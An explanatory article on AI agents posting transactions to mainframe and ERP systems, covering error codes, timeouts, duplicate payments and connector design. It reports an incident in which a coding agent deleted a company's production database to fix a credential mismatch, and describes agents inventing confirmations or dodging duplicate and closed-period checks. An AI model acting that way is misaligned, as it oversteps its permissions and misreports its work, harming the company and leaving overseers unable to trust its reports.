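# AI agents acting on transactional back-end systems: reading errors, handling outages and preventing fabricated results

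## How an AI agent carries out a transaction in a back-end system

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling software tools and processing their replies until it marks the task complete. Companies now connect agents to back-end systems, which hold the authoritative records of who owes what, what is in stock and which orders have shipped. A connected agent can post an invoice, change an order or start a job that pays several thousand suppliers. Unlike a wrong sentence in a chat, which does no harm until somebody acts on it, a wrong posting is in the books as soon as the agent makes it.

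Much of the difficulty arises because the agent never sees the records change. It receives a text reply that has passed through several layers of software, and it has to infer from that reply what happened. The reply usually matches the effect, meaning the actual change in the records, and someone who builds a demonstration may never see a mismatch. But any layer between the model and the records can introduce one.

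For example, a clerk tells an AI agent to post supplier invoice 7001, for 12,400 euros, in the company's ERP (enterprise resource planning) system, the shared software in which the company keeps its accounts, purchasing and stock. Posting the invoice records a debt to the supplier. That night a batch job, a program that processes many records with no user present, pays the invoices that are due. Nobody checks invoice 7001 in between, so the bank pays whatever is recorded in the ledger when the job starts.

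### Transactions and the systems that run them

A transaction is a set of changes that a system makes completely or not at all. Posting invoice 7001 requires at least two changes to the ledger, an expense of 12,400 euros and a matching debt to the supplier. If the system crashed after making only one of them, the books would not balance. The system therefore treats both changes as provisional until the program issues a commit, which makes them permanent, or a rollback, which discards them. IBM's *Units of work* explains that a later failure does not undo committed changes. Once the invoice is in the ledger, an agent can offset it only with another transaction, such as a reversal posting.

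Banks, insurers and large retailers run much of this work on mainframes, large computers built for very high volumes of transactions. IBM's *Mainframe workloads* (2010) divides the work into batch processing and online transactions, which a user starts and which often finish within a fraction of a second. Online transactions commonly run under CICS, IBM's transaction system, which lets many people use the same application and files at once. IBM's *Mainframes working after hours* describes hundreds or thousands of batch jobs that run later in a set order, during a "batch window" when fewer people are online, and consolidate the day's online transactions. Payroll and ledger postings often run this way, and according to IBM's *Batch modernization* the jobs need no manual intervention unless one ends with an error. A duplicate of invoice 7001 would be a valid record, so the job would pay it without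 an error.

Some transactions touch several databases, which must all reach the same outcome. IBM's *What is commit and rollback?* describes the usual procedure, two-phase commit. A coordinating program sends a PREPARE command to the software in charge of each database, and each replies whether it is ready. If all are ready, the coordinator logs a decision to commit and sends the order; if any is not ready, all of them roll back. Once logged, the decision is final, and a database that crashes afterwards must complete it on restart. Until the order arrives, a database that has reported ready has no information about the decision, a state IBM calls "indoubt". An agent that sends a posting and gets no reply is in much the same state, but it has no two-phase commit procedure to settle the outcome.

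### From an instruction to a record and back

On a good day, invoice 7001 takes this path:

1. The clerk types the instruction. The harness, the software around the model, sends it to the model together with a list of available tools and the arguments that each one takes.
2. The model produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool for posting invoices and fills in the supplier, the invoice number and the amount.
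3. The harness passes the call to a connector. Some harnesses first show it to a person for approval.
4. The connector translates the call into a form that the ERP system accepts.
5. The ERP system checks the data, makes its changes, commits them and assigns a document number.
6. The reply travels back through the connector and the harness and joins the text from which the model works.
7. The model makes another call, or writes to the clerk that it has posted the invoice.

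According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model only requests an operation. Other code runs it, and the model receives only the tool's description and the result.

Connectors come in several forms. An API is a set of operations that a system publishes for other programs to call. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server wraps such operations in an open standard so that any compatible agent can use them. In the July 2026 revision of Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a call contains the tool's name and arguments, and the result contains content for the model and an isError flag that marks a failure. Some mainframe applications have no API, but a connector can imitate the IBM 3270, the text terminal that staff once used. In AgentRetrofit's do-it-yourself blueprint, *AI Agent-driven data retrieval from Mainframe CICS screens*, the agent logs in, sends keystrokes to move between screens,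 and copies text off the display.

### Where the reply and the effect can differ

If the model fills in 1,240 euros by mistake, the ERP system will post 1,240 euros and report success. That report is accurate about the request the system received, even if the clerk intended something else.

An ERP system can reply to an agent before it has updated its database. In SAP's ERP software, which many large companies use, a program that issues the command COMMIT WORK normally resumes at once while a separate process carries out the update, according to SAP's documentation. If the programmer adds the words AND WAIT, the program pauses until it has the status of the update and can react to an error. The programmer makes this choice in the source code, and SAP's *Synchronous and Asynchronous Updating* says a user cannot change it while the program runs. An agent may therefore get a reply from a program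 that did not wait, in which case it knows only that the system accepted the work.

Outside programs often reach SAP through its standard business functions, called BAPIs, and SAP requires a separate call to commit or roll back their changes. A success reply to the posting call therefore doesn't show that the entry reached the ledger. IBM's support note *A failing commit in SAP is not recognized* describes such a case, which did not involve AI. The BAPI call succeeded, but the commit after it failed because SAP could not process the posting. The transaction manager in IBM's WebSphere software logged no failure, and the data were missing from SAP.

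Conversely, a change can take effect without the agent receiving a reply. In one of the two modes that IBM's *Resource recovery* describes, CICS commits changes at the end of each request, independently of the program that sent it. If the connector crashes just after the commit, the change remains but the agent receives no message about it.

Connectors add their own faults, because the connector's code sets the isError flag. An IBM maintenance fix changed the tools in the CICS MCP server so that they return errors that occur during a run to the client as errors, which suggests that some errors were not returned that way before.

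Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), which governs calls to remote servers, a server must treat a closed reply stream as a cancellation. It "should" stop work as soon as practical and must send nothing further about that request, but the rule does not reverse a commit that has already happened. Earlier versions let a client resume a broken stream and collect the messages it had missed. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) removes that option, so a broken stream loses the request and the client must send it again as a new request with a new identifier. Resending a read is harmless. But a harness that applies the rule literally to an interrupted payment of invoice 7001 will post it again, which is surely not the rule's intent, and the server cannot tell from the new identifier that the two requests are the same. An optional extension for long-running tasks can avoid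 this by letting the server return a task identifier, which the client can later use to check progress. Both sides must support the extension, and the identifier must arrive before the connection breaks.

The harness also filters what reaches the model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) separates errors in a tool's work, such as a date out of range, from protocol errors, such as unknown tools and server faults. A harness should show the model errors in a tool's work, and it may also show protocol errors. Other replies are incomplete by design. In Microsoft's Dynamics 365 ERP system, a reply from the MCP server includes at most 25 rows of form data. In its sample instructions, Microsoft directs the agent to issue a warning when it receives exactly 25 rows. If a supplier has 300 invoices and invoice 7001 is not among the 25 returned, the agent still cannot tell whether it exists.

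In the last step, the model writes a message to the clerk. In the basic loop that Anthropic describes, the harness keeps running tools until the model stops requesting them. No step in this loop checks the final message against the tools' replies or the ledger.

### Four ways for invoice 7001 to go wrong

| Failure | What comes back | What the agent does | What the overnight job does |
|---|---|---|---|
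| Misread error | A short code: the accounting period is closed, so the system refused the posting | Takes the code for a warning and moves on | Pays nothing, and the supplier waits |
| Duplicate posting | Nothing: the system committed the invoice, but the reply got lost | Posts the invoice again | Pays 24,800 euros |
| Action during an outage | A notice that the ERP system is offline | Finds that the payment file still accepts changes and adds 12,400 euros there | Pays a sum for which the ledger holds no invoice |
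| Invented confirmation | An empty reply | Gives the clerk a document number that no system issued | Pays nothing, and the clerk has stopped looking |

Many ERP systems can compare the supplier and invoice number with earlier postings. This check would stop the second posting of invoice 7001, provided that someone has switched it on and the agent does not change the number to get past the rejection. It would not catch the invented confirmation, which is never posted to the ledger. Microsoft's sample instructions include a rule against a similar failure. If the agent fails to create new data, it must not retrieve existing data instead.

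### Why older systems make this harder

Mainframes often report errors as short codes, meant for staff who have a manual at hand. In CICS, codes beginning with DFHAC indicate problems with transactions and their programs. Morgan (2025), in *Using the problem determination agent with CICS Transaction Server for z/OS*, describes an AI agent that IBM now supplies to explain these codes. A general-purpose agent that encounters such a code during a task may have no explanation of what it means.

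Delay is a separate problem. When an agent submits a batch job to make payments, the reply confirms only that the job has joined a queue. The job's completion code and output show whether it paid anybody, but they may not be available for hours. The agent has to fetch them with further calls, and its session may have ended by then.

The interfaces are also designed for trained people. An experienced clerk knows which line of a 3270 screen has the important message, but an agent receives only a grid of characters from the emulator. Modern business software can pose similar problems. Microsoft's form tools let an agent open forms, fill in fields and save them much as an employee would, but Microsoft's late-2025 documentation for the preview version lists several kinds of control that agents cannot operate. Agents also cannot use menu items that generate reports, which an employee might well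 use first to check whether 7001 had gone through.

The hardest problem for an agent that has lost a reply is finding out what happened to its request, because there are few ways to check. IBM's *Commit protocols and units of recovery for DBCTL* describes one that works between IBM's own systems. If a failure leaves DBCTL, the component that gives CICS programs access to IMS databases, unable to determine whether to commit, it requests the answer from CICS after the two reconnect. An AI agent is not part of that arrangement, and neither are many ordinary programs, since some of the facilities that connect clients to CICS do not support two-phase commit, as IBM acknowledges. Newer payment APIs often accept an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request, but an old posting program may have no field for one. The agent can still search the ledger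 for invoice 7001, but if the update is running in the background, the search may find nothing and the invoice may appear ten seconds later.

### What IBM, SAP and others now offer

Vendors have quickly opened these systems to agents, but the access they allow varies considerably. According to IBM (2025), its own CICS agents make only read-only requests and use the data to give advice specific to the customer's system. The CICS MCP server is on by default from version 6.3 (IBM, 2026, *CICS 6.3 is AI Ready!*). Another IBM product, z/OS Connect, turns existing mainframe API operations into MCP tools. The worked example in *Supercharge Your AI Agent with Live Mainframe Data Using z/OS Connect* (Smithson, 2025) looks up insurance customers and policies, but the mechanism is not restricted to lookups, so a company whose API can change a policy could offer that operation as a tool too. RSEAPI,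 a server for mainframe developers, gives the widest access. Version 1.2.5 lets agents submit batch jobs, monitor them, retrieve their output, manage datasets and run UNIX commands (McKnight, 2026, *What's New in RSEAPI 1.2.5*).

SAP has been more restrictive. Its API policy of 27 April 2026 permits integration with autonomous AI agents only through architectures that SAP endorses (SAP, 2026), though customers may still use another company's AI platform. The endorsed routes include an MCP Gateway, which adds access controls and logging in front of existing APIs, and Joule Studio, SAP's tool for building agents. Customers may also run their own MCP servers under conditions, but SAP warns that connecting one directly to raw transactional APIs brings "a significant risk of incorrect business transactions" when the agent writes data. SAP has an interest in giving this warning because it sells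 the alternative, but the warning is plausible given how many SAP functions need a separate commit. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers its own server, which it says lets agents "discover and act on live SAP data".

Microsoft goes furthest in treating the agent as an employee. In Dynamics 365, the agent works under a security role and can use only the forms and actions available to a person in that role. Tools for reading and changing data directly are now on by default, according to ERP Today's *Microsoft Gives AI Agents a Governed Path into Dynamics 365 ERP*. The sample instructions describe "an autonomous data entry agent" and tell it not to stop for user input unless the task is unclear, whereas the MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call. A company can follow both, because the harness can require approval regardless of the model's instructions.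 Because approval comes before the call, it may catch an amount entered as 1,240 euros when the invoice has 12,400, but it can't show whether a posting went through if the reply was lost.

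## Translating error codes into what happened

A person who approves a tool call can catch a wrong amount, but the agent still has to interpret the system's reply afterwards. The reply often contains a code such as -911, ASRA or CC 0008, from which a trained operator can infer a lot. The clerk who asked for invoice 7001 just wants to know whether it is in the ledger and, if not, what to do next.

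A connector can label each original reply from the back-end system with whether the requested change happened (yes, no, partly or unknown) and what the agent may do next (retry, correct the input, wait, or stop and report). The outcome alone doesn't determine the next step. A database deadlock and a closed accounting period can both leave the ledger unchanged, but the same request may well succeed a moment after the deadlock, while it will fail in the closed period until somebody reopens it.

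### How to work out the two answers

Someone who knows the system should do this before the agent goes live, because much of the necessary information is in manuals and local settings rather than in the reply. For each code, that person can go through the following steps:

1. Identify the component that issued the code and the environment in which it was running.
2. Find out what that component does with uncommitted changes when it issues the code. IBM's manuals often give this under "System action".
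3. Find the last commit before the failure. Everything up to that commit stays in the records.
4. Check whether any component will finish or repeat the work on its own. If so, the agent must wait, because a second request could produce a duplicate.
5. Decide whether the same request could succeed unchanged. A passing conflict allows a retry and invalid data needs a correction, but a cause that the agent has no authority to change calls for a report to a person.
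6. If steps 2 to 4 leave any doubt, enter the outcome as unknown and forbid a retry until a check of the records has settled it.

### Two Db2 codes for the same deadlock

Db2 is IBM's mainframe database. When two programs each hold a lock that the other needs, neither can continue, and Db2 breaks the deadlock by interrupting the work of one of them. It does much the same to a program that waits too long for a lock. In either case, the interrupted program usually receives SQLCODE -911 or -913. An SQLCODE is the number Db2 uses to report the result of a statement.

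Suppose a program running under CICS has recorded the expense for invoice 7001 and hits a deadlock while recording the debt to the supplier. According to IBM's *Lock contention, suspension, deadlock, and timeout*, code -911 means that CICS has undone every update in the current unit of work, including those outside Db2. Neither entry has been recorded, so the agent may retry. Code -913 means that Db2 has undone only the statement that failed. The expense entry is still pending, and the program should roll it back or terminate. If the program ignores the code and ends normally, CICS will commit the expense without the matching debt.

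A setting in the link between CICS and Db2 determines whether CICS rolls the work back, so two companies running the same program may need to translate the same error code differently. The meaning also varies by environment. In ordinary batch programs, IBM uses -911 for a successful rollback and -913 for a rollback that failed while the program kept running. In IMS, IBM's other transaction system, a program that processes incoming messages may get no SQLCODE. Instead, IMS ends the program with code U0777, undoes its uncommitted changes and schedules the transaction to run again. An agent that resends invoice 7001 on seeing U0777 may therefore have two requests in progress.

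Even a reliable -911 means only that the work since the previous commit was rolled back. IBM's *-911 THE CURRENT UNIT OF WORK HAS BEEN ROLLED BACK* warns that someone must re-enter the lost changes, and it advises long-running programs to commit often. If a program posts 300 invoices, commits after every 50, and receives -911 on the 120th, the first 100 are in the ledger and the rest are not. The request has partly succeeded, and resending all 300 invoices would post 100 of them twice.

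The word "timeout" is ambiguous here too. Both SQLCODEs come with a reason code, usually 00C90088 for a deadlock or 00C9008E for a timeout. This timeout means that Db2 ended a wait for a lock and reported it, whereas a network timeout leaves the caller without any report of the outcome. If a connector shortens both kinds of timeout to "timeout", the agent can no longer tell whether the request failed or its outcome is unknown.

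Occasionally a code's documented meaning is wrong. IBM's *PH06500* describes a defect in Db2 versions 11 and 12, closed in March 2019, in which Db2 issued -911 without rolling anything back. This happened when a deadlock or timeout prevented Db2 from loading a package, the prepared form of a program's SQL. The repaired version returns -913 to CICS and IMS instead. The defect was probably rare, but it is a reason to check the ledger before repeating a large payment, even when the code indicates a rollback.

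### CICS abends, including one that commits

IBM's *CICS Codes* (2023) has more than 300 pages of codes for abends, or abnormal ends, mostly four-character codes beginning with A. After an abend, the transaction's changes usually don't take effect. IBM's *Unit of work recovery* explains that if a transaction fails before its unit of work reaches a commit, the CICS recovery manager starts to back out the changes.

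ASRA, for instance, indicates a program check, an error that the processor detects in a running program. The cause is typically a bug or bad data, so an identical retry will probably fail too, and the agent should stop and report the error. But ASRA does not prove that the ledger is unchanged, because a program can intercept an abend and run its own recovery code. IBM's *Handling abends and program level abend exits* warns against ending that code with a RETURN command, because CICS then treats the transaction as having ended normally and does not back out its changes. If CICS issues a "backout successful" message, the connector should pass it on with the error code.

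The codes beginning with ASP are more awkward. They concern failures during a commit, and several of them arise while a system is indoubt, waiting for the coordinator's decision. Suppose the purchasing system coordinates, a CICS program updates the ledger, and the link between them breaks at that moment. Four neighbouring codes then have different outcomes:

- **ASPO:** CICS has committed the ledger changes without knowing the decision, because someone configured the transaction to do so. Invoice 7001 is in the ledger, but the purchasing system may have backed out its half.
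- **ASPP:** CICS has backed out the ledger changes, again without knowing the decision. The purchasing system may have committed.
- **ASPQ:** The error came after the decision, so the two systems agree, but the code alone doesn't show whether they committed or backed out.
- **ASPR:** This CICS system had no recoverable changes of its own. The outcome depends on the remote system, and IBM directs the user to that system's messages.

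An agent that assumes every abend means nothing happened, and retries, would post invoice 7001 twice after ASPO. IBM says that after ASPO or ASPP, CICS records its own decision and, once the link returns, issues messages showing whether the coordinator made the same decision. The agent should stop and report, and whoever takes over should look for those messages.

A company can instead configure CICS to wait. CICS then sets the unfinished work aside and settles it later, typically when the systems reconnect, according to IBM's *Resolving indoubt units of work (UOWs)*. Until then the outcome is unknown, and the agent has to wait too. Some unfinished work produces no error. If a program requests a rollback and CICS cannot complete it for certain files, CICS returns a normal response, keeps the records locked and tries again later.

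### Batch jobs: accepted, finished and successful

The agent may also submit the night's payment job, for example through the web interface for jobs on z/OS, the mainframe operating system. IBM's *Submit a job* shows a sample reply with the HTTP status "201 Created", the job number JOB00025, the job status INPUT and a null return code. A reply like this means the mainframe has accepted the job but has not made any payments yet.

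IBM's *JSON document specifications for z/OS jobs REST interface requests* defines the null as meaning that the job has not yet completed, but a model could easily take it for "no errors". In the same reply, a null status field would mean that the system could not determine the status, and a null subsystem field would mean that the primary subsystem processed the job. A connector should replace each null with its meaning.

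The job's status passes from INPUT to ACTIVE to OUTPUT, and when the job has finished, the return code shows how it ended. The code may be a completion code such as CC 0000, an abend, CANCELED, JCL ERROR (a fault in the job's control statements) or SEC ERROR (a failed security check). Each step also has its own result, and FLUSHED means that the step did not run. If a payment job writes a bank file in one step and transmits it in another, and the transmission step is FLUSHED, the file may exist although the bank has received nothing. The caller can also supply a web address for the system to notify when the job ends, which helps if the agent's session will be over by then.

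Completion codes look like a universal scale, and many programs follow the same rough convention. IBM's *Condition Codes* defines them for one file-management utility:

| Code | Meaning in this utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | The function ran as directed |
| 4 | A problem occurred, but the utility continued and did no permanent harm |
| 8 | The utility completed a function but bypassed major specifications, for example because an entry to delete did not exist |
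| 12 | The utility could not perform the function because of a logical error, such as inconsistent parameters |
| 16 | A severe error ended the rest of the commands |

An 8 here can be harmless, since the file to be deleted may already have been absent. The utility passes only the highest code to the operating system, so the code doesn't identify which command caused it. DFHDPLOY, which deploys applications to CICS, returns 8 for an error or for a timeout before the final change of state began. It returns another code after a timeout during the change, and IBM's *DFHDPLOY utility return codes* says that this code does not reflect whether the change succeeded.

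A company's own payment program may use yet another scheme. It might return 4 when it skipped some invoices, and 0 on a night when it found nothing to pay. The agent therefore needs a translation specific to that program, and it needs the job's list of payments as well as its code before it reports that a supplier has been paid.

HCL's *Verifying the use of Z Abend Investigator with COBOL* explains the system abend S0C7 as an invalid decimal digit or sign. If a field that should hold 12,400 contains letters, arithmetic on it can produce this abend. IBM's *PH09309* describes one such case, in which a COBOL program moves invalid data between numeric fields, and gives correcting the data as the local remedy. Rerunning the job unchanged won't help, and it may do harm because any payments the job has already committed remain in place. Db2 backs out only the abended program's uncommitted changes,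 as IBM's *Designing your application for recovery* says. Staff normally correct the data and restart the job from a checkpoint, if its programmers built in support for this.

### SAP: messages, commits and documents in transit

SAP's BAPIs return messages marked S for success, I for information, W for warning, E for error or A for abort. One reply can contain several messages, so a connector that checks only the first may find an S and miss an E further down. An E or A usually means the connector should roll back. An S means the function has prepared the posting, which still needs a separate commit call.

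After that call, the answer depends on whether the connector waited for the update. If it didn't, the agent may already hold a document number for invoice 7001 when the background update fails. The clerk will probably treat the number as proof that the document exists, but it doesn't. A connector should wait for the update where it can, and otherwise mark the outcome as unknown until somebody finds the document in the ledger.

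Companies also send invoices to SAP as IDocs, a standard format for exchanging business documents between systems. SAP may store an incoming IDoc first and post it later, so a delivery receipt doesn't show that the invoice was posted. Status 53 means SAP posted the document, 52 means it posted the document incompletely, and 51 means it did not post the document. After a 51, staff usually correct the cause and process the same IDoc again. If the agent sends a new IDoc in the meantime, the company has two requests to post invoice 7001, and the duplicate check may be the only thing preventing a double payment.

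A closed-period error means the system rejected the entry and posted nothing to the ledger. The agent should stop and report the error rather than change the posting date to an open month. The system might well accept the new date, but the date determines the month in which the company reports the expense, so the accountants should choose it.

### A translation table for invoice 7001

The table assumes a single invoice, with no earlier commit in the same request unless the row mentions one.

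| Native reply | Is the change in the records? | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Db2 -911 under CICS | No: CICS undid the unit of work | Retry with a new request |
| Db2 -913 under CICS | Unknown: earlier entries are pending, and the program decides their fate | Stop and report, unless the program confirms a rollback |
| IMS abend U0777 after a deadlock | Unknown: IMS undid the changes but will run the transaction again | Wait, and do not resend |
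| CICS abend ASRA with "backout successful" | No | Stop and report |
| CICS abend ASPO | Partly, perhaps: the ledger has the invoice, but the other system may not agree | Stop and report |
| CICS abend ASPR | Unknown: the remote system holds the answer | Stop and report |
| Payment job accepted, return code null | Unknown: the job has not finished | Wait for completion |
| Payment job ends with CC 0004 | Unknown without the program's own definition and payment list | Stop and report |
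| Payment job ends with S0C7 | Partly, if the job committed earlier payments | Stop and report, so that staff can correct the data and restart |
| SAP message type S, no commit yet | No | Nothing: the connector must issue the commit |
| SAP document number, commit without waiting | Unknown: the update may still fail | Wait, then look for the document |
| SAP refusal for a closed period | No | Stop and report, without changing the date |
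| IDoc status 51 | No | Stop and report, without sending a new IDoc |
| IDoc status 53 | Yes | Report the document number |

Few of these replies allow the agent to retry immediately. A company could relax the rules in some rows as it gains experience, for example by letting the agent correct a mistyped supplier number after an SAP error.

### What a connector loses on the way to the model

The Model Context Protocol's isError flag does not indicate whether a write took effect. A connector would reasonably set it to true for -911, ASPO and a closed period, although the ledger contains the invoice after ASPO and is unchanged after the other two. It would set the flag to false for a job that the mainframe has accepted, even if that job later abends. Protocol errors have a numeric code instead of this flag.

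A connector can use the rest of the result, as text or structured fields, to report the native code, the component that issued it and the two translated answers. After a deadlock on invoice 7001, the result might contain the code -911, the source "Db2 under CICS", the outcome "no" and the next step "retry". If the connector reduces the reply to "error", the model has to guess whether to retry or give up. If it reduces "201 Created" to "ok", the agent may tell the clerk that the supplier has been paid.

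Some tools pass on the original error message. For example, the job-submission command in Zowe, an open-source set of mainframe tools, reports errors from IBM's job interface verbatim. This helps because a strong model may recognise a mainframe error code such as S0C7 from its training. But a database error code such as -913 doesn't show what the company's own program did next, so the tool has to return an explanation of what happened along with the code.

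### Access and knowledge as limits on agents

A shortened error message can leave out details an agent needs. Pinto (2026), in *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases*, followed the coding agent Claude Code through eight incidents in ten days at a company that sends marketing messages. In one incident, the company's PostgreSQL database reported a deadlock and listed every process and lock involved. The application's logging code stored the report in a fixed-length field, which cut it off after the first process. The full report was in the database server's log, which the agent could not access.

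The agent couldn't find the cause of the deadlock, so it wrote code to roll back and retry. It wrote in a comment that the rollback would discard only the current stage's work, but the rollback also discarded uncommitted work from an earlier stage. A good translation of -911 is meant to prevent this mistake by making clear that a rollback covers the whole unit of work, so a retry has to repeat all of it. The eventual fix confined the retry to a savepoint, a marker within a transaction that a program can return to without losing earlier work.

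Five of the eight incidents depended on several processes running at once, and in all five the agent began with a wrong explanation. Pinto judged that the agent was limited only by lack of access in one of them, and by both lack of access and faulty reasoning in the other four. The agent needed no further access in the other three incidents. The study has no comparison group, and Pinto both directed the agent and classified its errors. About 79% of the model calls went to an open-weight DeepSeek model and 17% to Claude Opus, but Pinto did not record which model made which mistake. A stronger model might have avoided some of the reasoning errors, but it still couldn't have read the missing part of the deadlock report.

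For SAP, the evidence concerns an earlier step, when the agent fills in the request. Khan and Farea (2026), in *Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes*, built a graph that links the steps of a business process to the record types, fields and valid codes that each step uses. An agent can learn from it that a goods receipt follows a purchase order and that a standard order has the type NB. The baseline agent received ordinary text descriptions of the same services. Both agents used qwen3-coder, a 30-billion-parameter model, far smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

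On 81 tasks with several steps, run three times each, the agent with the graph completed 38.7% and the baseline 10.3%. A separate test used 56 requests that implied a particular SAP code without naming it:

| Context given to the agent | Runs that attempted a write | Of these, runs with an invalid call | Invented codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text descriptions | 127 | 100 | 60 |
| Text descriptions and lists of valid codes | 128 | 59 | 0 |
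| Full graph context | 101 | 3 | 0 |

The baseline agent invented plausible codes, such as "EX WORKS" for the delivery term EXW. Its most common error of this kind was using the purchasing code NB as a sales order type, which it did 19 times. Plain lists of valid codes were enough to stop these inventions, so a connector can easily get the same benefit by returning the permitted values with each "correct the input" answer. The graph largely stopped the agent from putting fields where they don't belong, but the lists did not. The agent with the graph was also more passive, making no tool calls in 45 of its 168 runs, compared with 19 for the baseline.

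These numbers come from a simulated back end that checked calls against the same descriptions Khan and Farea used to build the graph, which partly explains why there were almost no invalid calls. The simulation also had no commits, background updates or closed periods. Knowing the process was not enough for this model either. When the researchers gave each agent the correct service descriptions directly on a subset of 26 tasks, the agent with the graph completed only 25.6%, compared with 35.9% for the baseline.

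In *COBOL-Coder*, Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write COBOL, the language of many mainframe applications, and asked three professionals to compare its output with that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. All three picked COBOL-Coder as the most familiar with COBOL's conventions. When asked what they would need before using such models in real work, they wanted predictable handling of SQLCODE, file status (the equivalent code for file operations) and restarts after a failed job. The sample is small and the two comparison models are old, but these requirements closely match the cases above. The paper incorrectly describes SQLCODE as storing the most recent SQL statement; it holds that statement's result code.

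None of these three studies tested an agent on live mainframe errors. Their results support giving agents complete error reports and valid codes, but do not show how often a current model would misread an ASPO or a -913.

### An error that led an agent to delete a database

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task when it encountered what it later called a "credential mismatch". It tried to "fix" the mismatch by deleting the database volume, the storage that held the data. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours. Crane said that reservations from the previous three months were gone, although the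 company recovered its data two days later.

The explanation comes from the agent's answers when Crane questioned it afterwards. A model can produce a plausible reason that had little to do with its behaviour, so the explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The article doesn't reproduce the original error message. If the agent's description is accurate, it recognised the kind of error but chose the wrong response. A credential mismatch ordinarily means that a system has refused access and changed nothing, and that a person needs to supply or approve the right credentials. In the table's terms, the outcome was "no" and the correct next step was to stop and report. According to Crane, the agent already had a rule against destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission, but nothing outside the model blocked the call.

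## Finding out whether a write happened after a timeout

After a timeout, the agent knows only that no reply came in time, whereas in the "unknown" rows of the translation table it at least has a reply to start from. The write has an ambiguous outcome, meaning that the agent can't tell from what it has received whether the change took place. If it gives up, the supplier may go unpaid, but if it posts invoice 7001 again, the company may pay twice.

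### Five histories behind one timeout

Suppose the connector sends invoice 7001 to the ERP system at 16:00:00 and stops waiting at 16:00:30. The timeout fits five histories:

- The request never reached the ERP system, and the invoice will never appear.
- The system posted the invoice, but the reply got lost.
- The request is still in a queue, and the system will post the invoice later.
- The system did part of the work. A single invoice posts completely or not at all, but a request to post 300 invoices can stop after 150.
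- The system posted the invoice twice.

A write can happen more than once because software below the model may resend a request without reporting the retry to the model. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, Amazon's client libraries make up to three attempts by default, so one timeout may follow three requests. Some message queues also occasionally deliver a request twice, and the agent may well get an ordinary success reply when that happens.

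Never resending a request ensures that it takes effect at most once, and resending it until an answer arrives ensures that it takes effect at least once. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* calls both relatively simple. A supplier's invoice needs both guarantees, which engineers call exactly-once behaviour and which is harder to achieve.

### Why an empty search proves little

The obvious next step is a read-back, in which the agent searches the ledger for invoice 7001. If it finds the invoice with the right supplier and amount, the write happened. If it finds nothing, the request may have been lost or may still be in transit.

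*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that no amount of searching can close this gap. The proof compares a request that is lost for good with one that sits in a queue and runs after a long delay. Until the delayed request runs and becomes visible, every search returns the same result in both cases. An agent that always finishes the job when the request is lost must at some point resend it, since nothing else will post the invoice. In the delayed case, the agent has seen the same evidence up to that point, so it resends there too. The original request then runs, and the ledger has two postings.

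If an agent always resends within an hour and the ledger search lags by two minutes, for example, any request delayed by more than 62 minutes ends in a duplicate. This applies to every agent that acts only on what it can observe, however capable the model. Resending less often avoids some duplicates but leaves some lost requests unposted. An agent that resends in only 70% of the cases where the original request was lost will still post twice in 70% of the cases where it was long delayed.

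If a search right after a timeout finds no posting, the write hasn't finished, but it may still be in progress. Suppose that of every 100 timeouts, 60 involve a finished posting, 30 a request that never arrived and 10 a request still in progress. The search would find the 60 finished postings. If the agent resent the other 40, 10 would become duplicates, a risk of 25%. Waiting lowers the risk, but how fast depends on how long requests can stay in progress, which few companies have measured.

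Li's second proposition describes when an agent can safely retry without working out which of the five histories occurred. The agent can repeat the request with the same idempotency key until it gets an acknowledgement if the receiving system carries out each key at most once, returns the original result for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The original, the retry and any copy made by the network all have the same key, so at most one of them takes effect. Repeating until an acknowledgement arrives ensures that one does.

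### What to do next under each tool contract

The right response therefore depends on what the tool guarantees about repeated requests, searches and delays. These rules, like the error-code translations, should be in the connector before the agent goes live.

| What the tool offers | What to do after a timeout |
|---|---|
| It accepts an idempotency key | Repeat the request with the same key until a definite answer arrives, as long as the key is still valid |
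| Repeating the write is harmless, as with setting an order's status to "closed" | Repeat it, unless someone else may have changed the record since |
| No key, but a search and a known limit on processing time | Wait out the limit plus the search delay, then search, and resend only what is missing |
| No key, a search, but no known limit | Search, and if the change is not there, hand over to a person |
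| No key and no search | Hand over to a person |

In the third row, the wait is measured from when the connector sends the request. If the ERP system finishes or discards every posting within two minutes and its search lags by one minute, the agent can trust an empty result from 16:03:00 onwards. If the system usually finishes within two minutes but never discards slow requests, there is no time after which the agent can trust an empty result.

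A person who takes over from the agent needs the exact request, the time it was sent and the results of any searches. An accountant may be able to inspect the queue of pending updates, or block payment of invoice 7001 for the night to allow more time to check. An accountant who only repeats the agent's search has the same problem as the agent.

### The Limbo experiment

Li also measured how often agents get this wrong, using Limbo, a simulated company with six services: social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployments. Only billing and one social platform accept idempotency keys. Some searches are immediate, others lag by two or three minutes, and one platform has no way to list posts.

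Agents carried out twelve kinds of office task, such as charging several customers and then notifying the finance team. Each instruction ended with a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once. During a task, Limbo injected one of twelve faults into a chosen write:

- Four are timeouts on a single write. The service never executes it, executes it and loses the reply, executes it 90 seconds after the agent sent it, or executes it after a random delay of up to two hours.
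- Two are HTTP 500 errors, a server's general-purpose failure message. One comes with the change made and the other without.
- One is a timeout halfway through a batch.
- One is a double delivery, in which the agent sees an ordinary success.
- The other four, such as a rate limit or a renamed field, are clear refusals.

Replies to the ambiguous faults were the same whether or not the write had committed. To check that agents couldn't tell the difference, Li compared their first actions after a timeout in matched cases with and without a hidden commit. The actions agreed in 87% of pairs, at least as often as in two runs of the same case, which indicates that the replies didn't reveal the outcome.

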